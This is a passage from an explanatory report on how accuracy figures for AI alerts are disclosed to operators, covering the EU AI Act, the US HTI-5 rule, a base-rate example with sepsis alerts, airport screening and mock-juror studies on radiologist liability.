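Neither article specifically requires a success rate. A supplier could declare a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, and leave the buyer to work out how many alerts will be right. Du and colleagues found that students did worse when given figures of this kind than when given success and all-clear rates.

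Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output and disregard it when necessary. Article 26 requires the buyer to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires the system to show operators an accuracy figure, and a hospital could probably comply with a training course that described the system's weaknesses in words.

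The AI Act requires an accuracy figure, but the figure is allowed to stay in the manual. In Wisconsin, since *Loomis*, judges get a warning in the sentencing report itself, but the warning doesn't include an accuracy figure.

These requirements were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026. Amendments that entered into force six days before that date postponed them to 2 December 2027 (*EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case). For AI in regulated products, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to a timeline by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank (FPF (2026)). The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected, as reasons for the postponement.

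The same law lets the European Commission limit some requirements for AI in regulated products if the rules for those products already give equivalent protection. It also weakens a duty that affects operators more directly. Employers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, whether or not a system was high-risk, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

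The accuracy requirements may not apply to some of the systems in the earlier sections. The Act's list of high-risk police uses refers to systems that assess people, so it does not clearly cover a program that forecasts where burglaries will happen. Airport screening equipment comes under separate aviation security law, and the Act only obliges the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes technical specifications for screening equipment that uses AI.

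### The American rule for medical software

American hospitals keep patient records in software that often includes predictive tools, such as an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. From January 2025, a federal rule required certified record software with such a tool to give users 31 facts about the tool, known as "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule's removal, these covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and known risks, the data behind it, how its developer had validated it and how well it performed. In a survey cited in Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having certified software in 2024.

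The software had to make the facts available but did not have to display them. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), a summary by a health technology association, developers could display them directly, let users drill down to them or provide a link. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reported that developers had to give access only to a limited set of identified users. A nurse who received a sepsis alert might therefore have had to open another page to learn how accurate the tool was, or might not have had access to that page.

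In December 2025, ONC, the office that certifies the software, proposed dropping the requirement. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the existing rules for decision-support tools. The wider proposal drew more than 6,400 public comments, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The final rule, published on 28 October 2026 and in effect from 28 December, still removes the source attributes and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools.

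ONC's reason was that clinicians rarely opened the information while caring for patients. The evidence for this seems thin. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* attributes the claim to reports from developers, who had to pay for compliance. Even if the reports are accurate, they show only that busy clinicians don't look for a figure. A clinician who ignores a link might still use a success rate printed on the alert, as the combat identification study by Neyedli and colleagues suggests.

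The main readers of this information may have been the hospital teams that buy software and oversee its safety, rather than clinicians. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters opposed the removal, and that some said the information mattered most to these teams. They can compare products, reject a poor one or decide which wards should receive its alerts. They cannot pass the figure on to clinicians if they never receive it.

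Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts, and a large hospital group has more power to insist on it than a rural clinic. According to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), hospitals and clinicians objected that the change leaves them to vet the software themselves, and ONC may return to AI oversight in a later rule. Developers must still follow nondiscrimination law and, for some tools, the Food and Drug Administration's medical device rules. Nonalgorithmic notes that many tools in patient records fall outside those device rules.

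### A correct figure that is wrong for the hospital

Suppose that a supplier tests a sepsis alert on the records of 1,000 patients, half of whom had sepsis. Including so many cases is a sensible way to measure the detection rate without collecting a huge number of records. The alert detects 80% of the sepsis cases and raises a false alarm for 10% of the other patients. A hospital then uses it in an intensive care unit where 10% of patients develop sepsis, and on a general ward where 2% do. (All these rates are hypothetical.)

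| Per 1,000 patients | Base rate | True alerts | False alerts | Success rate | All-clear rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's test | 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% | 82% |
| Intensive care | 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% | 98% |
| General ward | 2% | 16 | 98 | 14% | 99.5% |

The supplier could truthfully state that 89% of the alerts in its test were right. A nurse on the general ward who read this in the manual would expect almost nine in ten alerts to be right, but on that ward about one in seven is.

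The difference can change what a doctor should do. If a doctor considers missing a case of sepsis four times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily, treatment is worthwhile when the chance of sepsis is above 20%. An alert in intensive care puts the chance above 20% on its own. An alert on the general ward does not, so the doctor there should examine the patient or order a test before treating, if there is time.

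A buyer can adjust the supplier's figures with a short calculation. The detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate is 8, so an alert multiplies the odds of sepsis by eight. On the general ward, the odds rise from 2:98 to 16:98, a probability of 14%. The hospital can calculate this only if the supplier discloses both rates, or discloses the base rate in the test along with the 89% success rate.

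The calculation also assumes that the alert detects sepsis equally well everywhere, which may not be true if patients on the ward have milder symptoms or fewer blood tests. The hospital should therefore check its own record as soon as it can. With 114 alerts on the general ward and 16 of them right, the true success rate is probably between 9% and 22% (95% confidence interval). This is precise enough to rule out the supplier's 89% and the intensive care unit's 47%.

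The hospital can count correct alerts by following up only the patients who had alerts, but to calculate the detection rate it must also find the cases the system missed. Early treatment can distort either count, much as patrols do in policing, because a patient who recovers quickly may never meet the definition of sepsis.

A single hospital-wide rate would be wrong for both units. If each had 1,000 patients, the combined rate would be 34%. A hospital that prints a rate on its alerts should therefore use the rate for the unit where the alert appears.

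A health insurance trial shows how much a record of operators' decisions can reveal. Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, is testing AI in six states to help decide in advance whether to cover certain treatments. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records of the trial through a lawsuit. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests, and that the share rose to 84% after human review.

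If the reviewers overturned none of the AI's approvals, they approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not approved. They would then have agreed with 42% of its non-approvals. This is a real success rate close to the 40% in the hot-spot example, although it treats the reviewers' decisions as correct. It might also be too high if some reviewers went along with the AI because they had seen its answer. A reviewer who knew the figure could expect to overturn more than half of the AI's non-approvals, but would still have to work out which ones.

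### Airport screeners

Airport screeners have a few seconds to decide from an X-ray image whether a bag might contain a prohibited item. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains that suspicious bags go for a further search, typically by hand and with a test for traces of explosives. Staff can therefore check an alarm from automated explosives detection. The students in the simulation by Manzey and colleagues rarely ignored alarms they could check, but a queue of passengers gives screeners a stronger reason to hurry.

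Screeners can learn very little about an explosives detector from real threats. Suppose, hypothetically, that the detector has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a screener sees 2,000 bags in a week. The screener should expect about 100 false alarms and almost certainly no bomb. Even after years of work, every alarm the screener has seen could have been false.

Many airports use threat image projection, in which a computer inserts pictures of weapons or bombs into X-ray images of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that people find fewer threats when threats are rare, because they become less inclined to report one. Projection makes threats appear more often and gives screeners frequent feedback, which they would otherwise lack.

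The feedback gives screeners experience of their own detection, not a stated accuracy figure for an automated detector. If the detector also responded to the projected pictures, screeners would get a distorted idea of how often its alarms are right. Suppose 20 of 1,000 bags contained a projected bomb, and the detector flagged 19 of them and 49 of the 980 harmless bags. Then 28% of its alarms would be right. If the airport switched off the projections, the rate would fall almost to zero, although the detector had not changed.

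The true share of explosives alarms caused by real bombs would also be close to zero. Telling screeners this could encourage them to dismiss alarms, but missing a bomb would be so harmful that even a tiny chance of finding one can justify a search. Requiring a search after every explosives alarm would be safer than asking each screener to weigh the figure.

Researchers could use the projected pictures to test the effect of disclosure by telling only some screeners the detector's success rate. They could then compare how often informed and uninformed screeners missed projected threats, both when the detector had raised an alarm and when it had not. None of the research described here has done this.

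### Jurors judging a radiologist

Some of the clearest evidence on disclosing AI error rates in medicine comes from a study of mock jurors. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge an imaginary lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each juror to one of five versions of the case, according to *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. One version involved no AI. In the others, the AI had either missed the abnormality too or found it, and some jurors also learned how often the AI was wrong.

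Each error rate was 100% minus the corresponding all-clear rate or success rate. Jurors whose AI had missed the abnormality read that 1% of its all-clears were wrong, an all-clear rate of 99%. Jurors whose AI had found it read that 50% of its alerts were wrong, a success rate of 50%.

| Brain bleed case | Jurors who sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and 1% of its all-clears were wrong | About 33% |
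| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |
| AI found the bleed, and 50% of its alerts were wrong | 48.8% |

The one-third figure comes from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), and the exact percentages come from AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology. With about 130 people in each group, the drop from 72.9% to 48.8% is too large to attribute to chance. When jurors in the cancer case were not given error rates, 78.7% sided against the radiologist if the AI had found the cancer and 63.5% if it had not.

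Both error rates helped the radiologist, although one made the AI look good and the other made it look bad. A juror who learns that the AI's all-clears are almost always right may conclude that a bleed the AI missed was hard to see, while one who learns that half of its alerts are false may think the radiologist had good reason to overrule one. The figures changed what the AI's answer implied about the radiologist. A general change in trust in the AI would not explain why both helped.

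The jurors may have given too much weight to the 50% error rate. If half of an AI's alerts for brain bleeds are right, each alert is a serious warning, and the radiologist should look at the scan again. If 1% of scans show a bleed (a hypothetical base rate), a scan with an alert is 50 times as likely to show one as an average scan. The patient's lawyer could accurately present that number to the jury, and the radiologist's lawyer could just as accurately present the 50% error rate.

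The 1% error rate needs the same comparison. At that base rate, a device that never raised an alarm would also be wrong in 1% of its all-clears, and its agreement with the radiologist would have no value as a defence.

The participants read a short description of a case instead of sitting through a trial with witnesses for both sides. They also judged a radiologist whose mistake they already knew about. Radiologists at work have to decide before they know whether an alert is correct, and the study does not show whether knowing an error rate would improve that decision.

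A follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, examined whether the radiologist's own behaviour affected how 282 people assigned blame after reading about a similar lawsuit. Bernstein told the medical journal AJMC (2026) that the findings suggested one possible solution, having radiologists interpret each image before seeing the AI's result and then again with it. This would also give the hospital a record of when the AI changed a radiologist's mind and whether the change was right. Without such a record, the hospital cannot tell whether showing radiologists a success rate helps them choose which alerts to follow.

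### How professionals might respond differently

Most of the experiments in the earlier sections used students or online workers who had just met the system. A radiologist may have seen hundreds of its alerts before anyone announces a success rate. In the speed-dating experiments, a record of 20 predictions was enough to weaken the effect of a stated success rate, so years of experience could weaken it much more. Giving the stated rate less weight would be reasonable only if the radiologist had learned which alerts were correct.

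Professionals also have skills that most participants lacked, so they may be right to give the AI's answer less weight. A hospital should not conclude that experienced staff are ignoring the accuracy figure just because they follow fewer alerts. It would have to check whether the alerts they reject are wrong.

Professionals also face more blame for their mistakes. A student who wrongly dismisses an alarm loses a few points, but a radiologist who dismisses a correct alert may face a lawsuit in which the patient uses the alert as evidence. The radiologist could protect themselves by ordering another scan after every alert, even when alerts are right too rarely to justify one for the patient's sake. Knowing how often the alerts are right would not remove this incentive, although the radiologist might feel freer to overrule the AI if a jury would also hear the figure.

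This is only an inference from the mock jurors' verdicts. To test it, researchers could show radiologists an AI's success rate and tell only some of them that a court would see the figure if a patient sued. They could then compare how often each group ordered another scan and how many abnormalities each group missed.
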